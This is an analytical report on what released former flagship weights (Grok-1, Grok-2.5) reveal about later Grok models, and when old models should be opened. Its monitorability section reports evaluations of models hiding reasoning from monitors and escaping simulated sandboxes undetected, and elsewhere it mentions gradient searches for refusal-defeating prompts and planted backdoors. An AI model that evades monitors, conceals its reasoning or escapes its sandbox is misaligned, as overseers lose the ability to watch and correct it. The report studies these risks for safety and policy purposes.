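where *c* is the chance that all four premises hold and *b* is the share of unrelated models that show the same behaviour. If nine in ten unrelated models give way to self-declared experts, *P* is 94%, but the researcher could have said 90% without downloading Grok-2.5. If only one in ten does, *P* is 47%, and the download has raised the estimate from 10%. A former flagship is most informative about traits that are rare in other models.

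The 80% is only an illustration. The real chances vary a great deal with the type of finding.

### The published file and the product

xAI published only the base model of Grok-1, so the first premise does not hold for anything related to conversation. It does hold for the architecture, which fine-tuning almost certainly did not change.

Grok-2.5 is closer to the product than Grok-1 because it includes post-training. xAI's description of it as a model "used at xAI" probably doesn't mean that only staff used it, since Musk called it the company's best model that year.

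Doubt about whether the released file is the exact model that was deployed is a limited problem for someone who measures a property of the file to predict the same property in Grok 4.7. If the file is only a close relative of the deployed model, it probably still has the same architecture and much of the same training.

### Predicting Grok-2.5 from Grok-1

The two releases allow one test of whether xAI keeps its designs. In mid-2024, a researcher who had only Grok-1 might have predicted that the next model would have the same architecture, and the release of Grok-2.5 makes it possible to check that prediction.

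| Property | Grok-1 | Grok-2.5 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 64 | 64 | Right |
| Experts per layer | 8 | 8 | Right |
| Experts chosen per token | 2 | 2 | Right |
| Key and value heads per layer | 8 of each | 8 of each | Right |
| Vocabulary | 131,072 | 131,072 | Right |
| Cap on attention scores | 30 | 30 | Right |
| Hidden size | 6,144 | 8,192 | Wrong |
| Width of each expert | 32,768 | 16,384 | Wrong |
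| Dense branch beside the experts | None | 32,768 wide | Wrong |
| Embedding tables | One, shared | Two | Wrong |
| Total parameters (billions) | 315.7 | 269.5 | Wrong |
| Active parameters (billions) | 83.8 | 114.9 | Wrong |

The even split means little because choosing different rows would change it. But the prediction was more accurate about the general layout than about sizes. The predicted total parameter count was 17% too high and the active parameter count was 27% too low, so anyone relying on the prediction would have underestimated the cost of running the model.

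Predicting Grok-2.5's design from Grok-1 would have been more accurate than assuming that the new model would be larger or follow the industry trend toward more experts. The total parameter count fell, and xAI kept eight experts per layer, even though DeepSeek had already published a model with 64 and other developers were also increasing the number.

Announcements were sometimes better evidence than the weights, though. Grok-1 could take 8,192 tokens of text, and nothing in its file indicated that Grok-2.5 would take 131,072. Readers of the Grok-1.5 announcement of March 2024 would have expected about that much.

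It would also help to know why xAI kept certain design choices. Eight experts and eight key heads divide evenly among the eight GPUs of a standard server, which may be the only reason xAI kept those numbers. That reason may no longer apply, since BestHub reports that xAI optimised V9-Medium, the base of Grok 4.5, for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia also sells in racks that link 72 GPUs. This is speculation, but it shows how a design choice can carry over to one generation and not the next.

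### What is public about the later models

xAI has not published the architecture of any Grok after Grok-2.5. For size, the public has had to rely mostly on Musk's posts.

| Model | In use | Total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 316 billion | Count from the weights |
| Grok-2.5 | 2024 | 270 billion | Count from the weights |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1.7 trillion | Report by DeepLearning.AI |
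| Grok 4.2 | May 2026 | 0.5 trillion | Musk |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 1.5 trillion | Musk |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.5 trillion | Musk |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | 2.1 trillion | Musk |

The figure for Grok 4 comes from *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) confirms the jump from Grok 4.2 to the V9 base, reporting that V9's 1.5 trillion parameters made it about three times the size of the model then in production. The last two figures come from a July post by Musk, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered in *马斯克：Grok 4.6将于8月7日发布* (2026).

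If all these figures are right, Grok 4.2 was less than a third the size of Grok 4, and Grok 4.7 is nearly eight times the size of Grok-2.5. Grok-2.5 is smaller than Grok-1, so a trend line through the two open models would not have predicted these changes.

Musk's figures come from an interested party, and outsiders can check only the dates. He expected Grok 4.6 around 7 August, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) dates its release to 12 August. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* used another of his posts to put the launch of Grok 4.7 at about 12 September, but it came out on 21 September. Musk had also said that Grok 4.7 would be slightly slower to serve than Grok 4.6, while SpaceXAI says it runs at the same speed. On size, the company's announcement confirms only that the new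 base model is larger.

Even a correct total parameter count would not reveal how many parameters are active. If Grok 4.7 used the same share per token as Grok-2.5, about 43%, it would have 895 billion active parameters. At two operations per active parameter, an H100 working at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed would process about 440 input tokens a second. At the November rental price of $3.92 an hour, that would cost about $2.50 per million tokens, more than the $2 SpaceXAI charges for input. With a share of 5%, closer to that of other recent models, the cost would be about 30 cents. SpaceXAI has its own machines and may pay much less than the rental price, so the higher share remains possible, but the comparison makes a much sparser design more plausible than Grok-2.5's proportions would suggest.

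### New base models and reused ones

On 28 June 2026, Musk said that the company would release a model "trained entirely from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to the Chinese financial news report *马斯克：今年每月都发布一个全新大模型* (财联社, 2026). That schedule would seem to make any old release irrelevant within weeks.

The company doesn't seem to have kept to it. Grok 4.6, the August model, had the same stated size as Grok 4.5, and Musk had promised improvements in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rather than a new base model. A new base came only with Grok 4.7, which was still listed as the flagship afterwards. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that AI companies often reuse a base model across several releases.

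Two models are therefore more likely to be similar if they share a base than if their version numbers are close. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 probably share most of their pretraining. If SpaceXAI published Grok 4.5, researchers could learn a lot from it about Grok 4.6 and much less about Grok 4.7. The company plans to publish Grok 4.2 instead, which has an older base than any of these three.

Grok-2.5 is even further from Grok 4.7, separated by at least three new bases (those of Grok 3, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 itself). If each new base kept half of the previous design, as in the twelve rows above, an eighth of Grok-2.5's features would remain. The true share may be higher, because xAI may have good reason to keep a choice it has already kept once.

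Training a model "from scratch" means starting from random weights, but a developer can still reuse the architecture, the tokenizer, the text collection and the post-training methods. xAI could not have produced Grok-2.5 simply by continuing to train Grok-1, because their weight matrices have different shapes, yet the two models share half the properties in the table. A finding about particular neurons would not apply to a successor trained from scratch, though a finding about the effect of a training method might.

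### Findings that depend on what xAI kept

Knowing that xAI kept a feature in a later model helps researchers apply a Grok-1 finding to that model only if the finding depends on that feature. Lo and colleagues report three results about Grok-1's experts that can be sorted by whether they depend on features xAI kept, at least for Grok-2.5.

Grok-1 had a low share of active expert neurons partly because it used the GELU activation function. Grok-2.5 appears to use GELU too, so it should also have many inactive neurons.

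Grok-2.5 also has the normalization step that probably kept Grok-1's layer outputs from growing with depth, so that result should carry over as well.

The third result, that all eight experts gave similar outputs, is less certain to hold for Grok-2.5. If the outputs were similar because every expert had learned the same common component, Grok-2.5's dense branch could have taken over that component, since it processes every token, and the experts would have less in common. If the outputs were similar for another reason, such as the experts' large size, the dense branch might make little difference.

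Both models are open, so researchers could check all of this. The easiest check is whether the experts' weights are as unrelated in Grok-2.5 as in Grok-1. One layer's experts take up 6.4 gigabytes, so an ordinary computer could compare them a layer at a time without running the model. The other checks require a machine that can run Grok-2.5. No one seems to have published any of these checks, although they would test most directly whether findings about one Grok apply to the next.

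For the closed models, researchers can only make conditional predictions, for example that Grok 4.7 should have many inactive neurons if it still uses GELU. Such predictions are scientifically legitimate, but they aren't much use to someone who needs to know how Grok 4.7 works today.

### Probes and steering directions across models

Much interpretability research looks for directions in a model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations, such as whether the model can answer a question correctly. A steering direction is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it answer "I don't know" more often.

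Neither can move directly between models with different hidden sizes. A probe for Grok-1 has 6,144 numbers and Grok-2.5's activations have 8,192, so a researcher needs a map between them. The simplest is a matrix *T* that turns the new model's activations *h* into the old model's format. The old probe *w* then gives the score

$$w\cdot(Th) = (T^{\top}w)\cdot h$$

so *Tᵀw* serves as a probe for the new model. For the two Groks, *T* would have about 50 million entries, which the researcher would fit by running the same texts through both.

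*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) transferred probes and steering directions between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. Both were for the property "unknown", meaning that the model lacked the answer. The probes kept 89% to 96% of their performance after transfer, but the steering directions kept only 30% to 79% of their effect on questions that the model got wrong while unsure. In one case, a transferred direction made Gemma decline to answer such questions 7 percentage points more often, compared with 1 point for a random direction of the same strength.

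Methods for reading a property therefore carried over better than methods for changing behaviour. One reason may be that a probe can succeed by detecting any trace of the property, even if the model doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues caution against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network.

The carried probes also flagged confident errors, the ones users most need to hear about, 15 to 32 percentage points less often than unsure ones. One model's confident errors are a poor guide to another's, since the share that another model also made ranged from 9% to 63%. Those two extremes probably both describe the overlap between Qwen, which made 83 confident errors, and Gemma, which made 576, because 52 shared questions would be 63% of Qwen's and 9% of Gemma's.

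This analysis was exploratory and compared models from different developers. Two generations from one developer might match better, but the closest evidence on that is mixed. In the sentence-deletion study by Chlenski and colleagues, Llama 3.3 closely matched Llama 3.1, but GPT-4o's leanings were no closer to GPT-4.1's than to Llama 3.3's. The two Llama models may have matched better because they are the same size and probably share a pretrained base.

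*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used another design, which measured how well steering vectors transfer between differently trained models of the same generation. The study trained vectors for one version of Qwen2.5 and added them to another, using the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions. It then recorded the change in scores on four sets of mathematics problems. Repeating the experiment between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, with a map to convert the vectors where the sizes differ, would measure transfer across generations, which is what matters for a former flagship.

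DeepSeek's flagships would make an even better test, because DeepSeek kept its expert design from V3 to V4 but replaced its attention mechanism. Researchers could transfer probes to V4 from both V3 and an unrelated open model. The difference between the two scores would show how much the shared developer adds. If directions tied to the experts transferred and those tied to attention did not, that would be good evidence that researchers can predict which findings still hold in a successor from its design alone.

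None of these methods can map Grok-2.5 to Grok 4.7. Fitting a map requires activations from both models, and SpaceXAI does not provide them for Grok 4.7, which is closed.

### Testing a prediction through the paid interface

Outsiders can still test predictions about behaviour. A researcher could collect 200 yes-or-no opinion questions that Grok-2.5 and Kimi K3 answer differently, then put them to Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. If Grok 4.7 matched Grok-2.5's answers on 62% of them and DeepSeek V4 matched on 48%, the 14-point gap would be nearly three times its standard error, which is reasonable evidence of a resemblance between the two Grok models. Factual questions would be less suitable because the newer models would agree with each other simply by being right.

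Getting 200 answers from Grok 4.7 would cost $6, at $6 per million output tokens and 5,000 tokens per answer, including reasoning. Most of the expense would come from running Grok-2.5.

A positive result would show that the behaviour carried over, but not that the same mechanism produces it in both models. Grok 4.7 could express the same opinion as Grok-2.5 because of new training data, for example. Once researchers have measured Grok 4.7's behaviour directly, they no longer need Grok-2.5 to predict it, though the older model could still provide a possible explanation.

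### Behaviour from outside the weights

Some of what users see comes from the software and instructions around a model rather than from its architecture or training. In July 2025, shortly before the launch of Grok 4, the Grok chatbot on X posted a series of antisemitic replies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025). xAI apologised publicly a few days later. It said the cause was a software change that had fed the chatbot outdated instructions, not the underlying language model.

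If that account is right, someone with the weights of the model then in use could have run it without those instructions and seen nothing unusual. The weights would still have mattered, since another model might have ignored the same instructions. A researcher with both the weights and the text of the instructions could have removed one line at a time to find which line mattered.

Search tools cause a similar problem. DeepLearning.AI reports that Grok 4's answers draw on posts by X users, including Musk. Training may explain why the model looks up those posts, but its answers also depend on what the posts contain on the day it searches.

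A company can change this sort of behaviour in an afternoon, but it changes the architecture only when it trains a new base model. A former flagship can therefore be a fair guide to how its successor is built but a bad one to its responses.

### Behaviour that appeared after 2024

Developers have since added abilities that a 2024 model barely has. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee these models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

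According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested managed problems of six minutes at most. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

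AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without being detected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Those figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there. AISI tested a version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

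Grok-2.5 is unlikely to show much of this. xAI released it before its first reasoning models and before it trained Grok to work for hours with software tools. A group that ran the sandbox test on Grok-2.5 would probably see clumsy attempts or none. Taking that as reassurance about Grok 4.7 would be a serious mistake. Capabilities can change a lot even between consecutive flagships. On a test of multi-hour work in a command-line terminal, SpaceXAI reports 20.3% for Grok 4.6 and 38.0% for Grok 4.7, which came out less than six weeks later.

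The old models could still provide a starting point for measuring a trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces two of these abilities to different sources. Reasoning without written steps improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes to architecture. Control over what the written reasoning contains can increase with reinforcement learning and with training data written by other models.

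The first ability should therefore exist in a weak form in Grok-1 and Grok-2.5, and researchers could measure it. If Grok-1 could solve problems that take a student 20 seconds and Grok-2.5 could solve ones that take a minute, those times would be two early points on xAI's own curve. The researchers would have to allow for post-training, which only Grok-2.5 has had.

The released models reveal little about their successors' control over written reasoning, because the training that increases it mostly came later. SpaceXAI used Grok 4.5 to rewrite fine-tuning examples for Grok 4.6, then gave Grok 4.7 a longer run of reinforcement learning. If OpenAI's findings apply to other companies' models, both steps, which the open models did not go through, could have made Grok's written reasoning harder to rely on.

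### Which findings should carry over best

The table ranks findings about Grok-2.5 from most to least likely to hold for Grok 4.7. The order is a judgement based on the evidence above, since no one has measured which findings carry over between Grok models.

| Finding about Grok-2.5 | Should it hold for Grok 4.7? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour that most other open models share | Very likely | It doesn't depend on xAI, so Grok-2.5 adds little |
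| The broad layout, such as the use of experts and the placing of normalization steps | Likely | xAI kept it once, and it remains common in the industry |
| Memorised passages from widely copied public text | Fairly likely | Larger models tend to memorise more, but the training data may have changed |
| The activations contain readable information about a property, such as not knowing an answer | Fairly likely | Probes carried over well even between developers |
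| A steering direction has a certain effect | Uncertain | Directions lost 21% to 70% of their effect between developers |
| Exact sizes, number of experts and share of active parameters | Unlikely | Several changed in one generation, and at least three new bases have followed |
| Refusals, opinions and tone | Unlikely | They depend on post-training and on instructions that the company can change at any time |
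| The role of one particular neuron or expert | Very unlikely | A new base starts from different random weights |
| Inability to reason at length, use tools or evade a monitor | Almost certainly not | Later training aimed at the first two, and the third has grown in other frontier models |

It is hardest to tell whether later models have memorised the same text as the released ones. Musk said that the training data for Grok 4.2 had serious faults in quality and coverage, which suggests that the company changed its text collection for later models. But a famous speech or a popular software licence appears so often online that almost any collection would include it. A private person's address from a single web page is much less likely to have remained in the collection. Researchers can test for either by giving Grok 4.7 the opening words, though a filter could hide a passage that the model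 has memorised.

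## Whether waiting makes a release safe and still useful

In *Request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user asks the company to publish text-davinci-003, an early assistant model that it withdrew in January 2024. The user argues that the model no longer competes with anything OpenAI sells, that it has great research value as one of the first large models trained on human feedback, and that xAI set a precedent by releasing Grok-1.

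The same reasoning could apply to any old flagship model. Anyone who applies it has to claim that a release adds less risk as equally capable open models appear, that the commercial secrets in the files lose value, and that the model's research value falls more slowly than either the risk or the value of the secrets.

### Added risk

Added risk, often called marginal risk, is how much a release raises the chance of harm, given what people can already use. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 would-be attackers can complete some step of a cyberattack with existing tools, and 41 could after a new model came out. The added risk is one in 1,000, even if the new model could help all 41.

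The usual method for assessing the risk of an open release comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its six steps. An assessor specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and examines existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of the risk the release would add, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged this way. The comparison with existing risk matters because users can remove the safeguards from open weights and a developer can't recall a release.

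xAI has published no such analysis for either Grok, so outsiders have to rely mainly on general benchmarks.

### Grok-2.5 and its open rivals in August 2025

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares the December 2024 version of Grok-2, which may be the one xAI published, with open models available by the time of the release.

| Model | Weights published | Score | Uncertainty range |
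|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.8 | 135.3–148.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, first version | January 2025 | 139.9 | 137.4–145.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 130.2–137.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 131.1 | 127.5–136.6 |
| Grok-2, December version | August 2025 | 130.8 | 128.2–135.3 |

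Grok-2 was 15 points behind the Qwen model, the open leader. That is about twice the average gap between the best open and closed models, which Epoch AI put at about 7 points in October 2025. DeepSeek had released a model with a slightly higher score two weeks after the December version of Grok-2. The first DeepSeek-R1, whose score range lies entirely above Grok-2's, had been available for seven months when Grok-2.5's weights were released.

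Gemma 3 27B fits on one GPU. Going by its score, someone who wanted a model as capable as Grok-2.5 for a harmful purpose already had one that was far cheaper to run.

Grok-2.5's low general score seems unlikely to hide a dangerous speciality. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. The larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Grok-2.5 would have had to be much better at biology than at everything else to add anything to what these open models already offered.

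The evidence that releasing Grok-2.5 added little risk is therefore strong, but the wait may have had little effect on that risk. Grok-1 was released after only four and a half months, while it was still xAI's best model, and Mixtral had already performed about as well as Grok-1 in the Vector Institute's small test. Both Groks were low-risk releases largely because xAI was behind the leading developers.

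The case is even clearer for Grok 3, whose beta version has a score of 139.2 from Epoch AI, slightly below the first DeepSeek-R1, an open model released four weeks earlier. A version of Grok 3 that reasoned at length might have scored higher, but open models have since improved so much that added risk is a poor explanation for xAI's failure to publish Grok 3 on time.

An open release of Grok 4 would have had to wait nearly seven months after the model's July 2025 launch for an open model to pass it. Grok 4 scored 147.4 at launch, and the first open model in Epoch AI's list to score higher was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, at 148.2.

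### How long a leading developer would have to wait

Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Hugging Face's autumn report gives a range of two to five months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. If a leading developer waited four months to release its flagship openly, the model would, on average, roughly match the best open model.

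Basing an irreversible release on the average gap between open and closed models is risky, especially since the gap differs between fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Mozilla reports that the closed model Claude Fable 5 led the open-weight Kimi K3 by 92 rating points on a test of professional knowledge work. By the usual formula, graders would prefer Claude's work about 63% of the time.

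Equal scores may also overstate how similar two models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) observes that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open ones with the same scores. If so, releasing a flagship could still add some risk when an open model first matches its scores. At the current pace, waiting about a year would leave a reasonable margin, while three months would usually be too short for a leading developer.

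Some critics object to the added-risk test itself. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls that comparison a "moving target" that the company applied without external oversight. If each release may be 2% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available, ten successive releases could raise the level of danger by 22%, even though each one looks harmless. But Grok-2.5 was well behind the leading open models, so it did not raise the baseline for later releases.

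The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) raises a different objection, that a comparison on the day of release doesn't show how much harm will follow, because people can fine-tune the model later. This is a limited concern for an old flagship, since anyone planning to fine-tune a model for misuse could start from a stronger one.

Others think developers shouldn't wait at all. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes an unspoken consensus among companies to release models openly if they are behind the frontier and keep frontier models closed. It argues that this leaves everyone dependent on a few firms because of undemonstrated risks, and that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That judgement was about the models of August 2025, so it is much weaker support for openly releasing the flagships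 of late 2026 on the day they launch.

A model's age is, at best, a rough substitute for testing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing each release on demonstrated safety and the risk in context, and Anthropic has called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Current practice falls far short of this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released since the start of 2025. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation approaches, and most met none.

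### What the Grok files gave away

Outsiders learned a lot about architecture from the two Grok releases but almost nothing about how xAI trained the models. A rival trying to improve its mixture-of-experts layers in August 2025 would have learned more from DeepSeek's technical reports.

This supports the claim that old files contain few valuable secrets, but it is weak evidence that waiting made them safe to publish. xAI released Grok-1 five months before it launched Grok-2, and the two models shared six of the twelve design features compared earlier. A competitor could therefore have guessed much of Grok-2's layout before its launch. There is no sign that this hurt xAI, so the secrets in the files were probably never worth much.

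A frontier developer may have more to lose from releasing old weights. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, considers it unreasonable to ask Anthropic to release its retired weights because they would expose trade secrets. Anthropic's old models might contain design ideas that rivals still lack, and the Grok releases don't show whether they do.

The claim that waiting makes an old model's secrets worthless to competitors also conflicts with the claim that the model is still useful for research on its successors. Studying the old model helps researchers understand newer ones only if the developer reused something from it, and whatever the developer reused may still be a secret worth protecting. If the developer changed everything, releasing the old model is commercially harmless but reveals little about newer ones.

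Releasing the weights also creates a legal risk for the developer that may not fall as the model ages. Anyone with the weights can test which copyrighted or private passages the model has memorised, and a publisher could use the results in court. A company may worry more about this than about imitation, though no developer in these cases has given it as a reason.

### The same flagship after 3, 12 and 30 months

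Suppose a leading developer launches a flagship model, replaces it after six months and shuts down the hosted version after two years. It could publish the post-trained weights three, 12 or 30 months after launch. If open models trail the frontier by four months, the flagship would be about a month ahead of them in the first case, eight months behind in the second and 26 months behind in the third.

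| Study | After 3 months | After 12 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how the current product behaves | Worth doing | Only as a source of predictions to test | Not worth doing |
| Find weaknesses the developer can still fix | Worth doing | Worth doing if the successor may share them | Rarely worth doing |
| Predict the design of later models | Worth doing | Worth doing if the base model is still in use | Mostly out of date |
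| Find what the product had memorised | Worth doing | Worth doing | Worth doing |
| Repeat published experiments on the product | Possible without the file | Possible without the file, but easier with it | Worth doing, and impossible without the file |
| Develop interpretability methods | Worth doing | Worth doing | Worth doing if the model is cheap to run |
| Trace change between generations | Needs another open generation | Needs another open generation | Needs another open generation |

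Releasing a model's weights while people still use the hosted version creates a risk that a comparison with other open models would miss. An attacker could use gradients computed from the weights to search for prompts that defeat the model's refusals, then try those prompts on the live product. This risk largely disappears once the developer retires the hosted model, although some of the prompts might work on its successor.

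An released model loses most of its value for studying the developer's current product within months, when the developer replaces it, but very little of its value for studying the old product. Replication depends more on the released weights once the hosted version is gone. Research value therefore outlasts the risk and the developer's need for secrecy only for questions about the old model itself and for general methods.

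For a leading developer, the best time to release a flagship model openly is probably soon after open models have clearly passed it in the most dangerous fields. At the current pace, that is between seven months and a year after launch. Waiting 30 months instead of 12 would add little safety and would lose most of what the weights could reveal about newer models. xAI released Grok-2.5's weights after either eight months or a year. If it still hasn't released Grok 3's by August 2027, that wait will have reached 30 months.

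### Who chooses the date

When a model's age is the justification for releasing it, the developer still decides what to release and when. It can pick a model that makes it look good, omit the base version or wait until a controversial behaviour is no longer news. It can also miss the date it announced, as xAI did with Grok 3, so a research group can't plan a two-year project around a release date posted on X.

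As an alternative to releasing old flagships, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring every frontier developer to publish a small "analog" model within one to three months of deploying its flagship. The developer would distil the analog from the flagship, train it on the same data and keep it to between 0.5% and 5% of the flagship's size. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759. For Grok 4.7, which Musk says has 2.1 trillion parameters, the analog would have 10.5 to 105 billion.

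The proposal would provide timely material and expose fewer secrets, but it depends on findings from small models carrying over to very large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which a steering vector from a model with half a billion parameters suppressed a planted backdoor in models with 1.5 and 3 billion. It cut the rate at which the backdoor was triggered from almost 100% to below 5%. In another experiment, vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked in one with 8 billion. These are good results, but a model with 2.1 trillion parameters is about 260 times as large as one with 8 billion.

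They compare their plan to drug regulation, in which companies disclose formulas and rivals can make generic versions after the patent expires. The comparison arguably fits former flagships better, since the public gets the actual product after a period of exclusive sales. But the law sets the length of a patent, while developers choose when to release their old models. A developer could come closer to a fixed term by committing in advance to publish within, say, 60 days of open models passing its flagship on a named set of tests.

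### History and replication

For historians and people repeating old studies, a late release is much better than none. Users have little control over access to a closed model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it after complaints, and then announced that the model would be retired from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, while leaving developers' access unchanged for the time being (OpenAI, 2026). vale.rocks' *AI model history is being lost* points out that independent researchers can't compare a retired closed model with a new one, and argues that this helps companies avoid accountability. A reader replied that many arguments about misalignment predict differences between models, so testing those arguments requires access to old models.

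Cohen, who writes about scholarship and technology, asks whether an accurate scholarly record requires preserving the models that researchers used. Cohen notes that even this may not be enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Open weights solve part of that problem, because a researcher can record the probabilities behind an answer or generate 1,000 answers and report how they vary, and someone else can repeat the measurement years later.

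A series of models is more useful for research than the same models studied separately. Five comparable generations would let a researcher compare each one with the next and see whether a trait grew steadily or appeared all at once. xAI's two releases don't yet allow even one clean comparison between successive generations.

### Keeping the weights without publishing them

A developer can preserve a model without releasing it publicly. *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2024) calls for retirement methods that balance developers' reasonable interest in restricting access against the value of history and continuing research.

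In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to publish any weights. Anthropic listed the loss of research on past models among the downsides of retiring them, along with effects on users, safety risks and the more speculative possibility that models have welfare.

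Storing the weights costs very little. A model the size of Grok-2.5 fits on an ordinary hard drive, and keeping it leaves every later option open, including release. But outside researchers can't use weights that are only stored, and the promise to keep them ends if the company shuts down. thezvi suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights in that case, until they are safe to release.

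Running old models is the expensive part. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. At November 2026 prices, renting one machine with eight H100s, enough for Grok-2.5, would cost about $275,000 a year if it ran all the time, or about $38,000 a year if researchers booked it for 100 hours a month.

Anthropic has tried a limited form of continued access. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through its API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not committed to doing the same for other models. Opus 3 is a useful comparison for Grok-1 because it launched in March 2024, the same month xAI published Grok-1. Researchers can still question Opus 3, a complete assistant with a well-known character, but they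 can't examine its activations. They can examine all of Grok-1's internals, but the release doesn't include the chatbot that people talked to.

### Supervised access for researchers

A developer could let approved researchers run experiments on weights that stay on its own machines, which would provide much of what both approaches lack. Researchers could read activations, switch off experts or compare a base model with its post-trained version, a comparison that neither Grok release allows. The developer could also withdraw access if it discovered a danger, which it can't do once the weights are published. The NNsight and NDIF project already offers this kind of remote experiment on open models.

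The host would have to limit what leaves its servers, because a researcher with unlimited access to precise activations could gradually copy the model. A matrix that takes in 8,192 numbers can be determined exactly from 8,192 suitable pairs of inputs and outputs. The host could return only summary results, such as a probe's accuracy, or cap the raw data each project receives.

Independence is harder to secure, because a company that approves each project can refuse the ones likely to embarrass it, and other researchers need its permission to check a result. One of the commentators thezvi quotes suggests having a trusted third party run old models, which would help. A university consortium or a government institute could hold the weights, choose projects by published criteria and guarantee access for replication.

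A developer could also offer supervised access to its current flagship, whereas a delayed open release covers only older models. With that access, a researcher could measure Grok 4.7's activations directly instead of inferring them from Grok-2.5.
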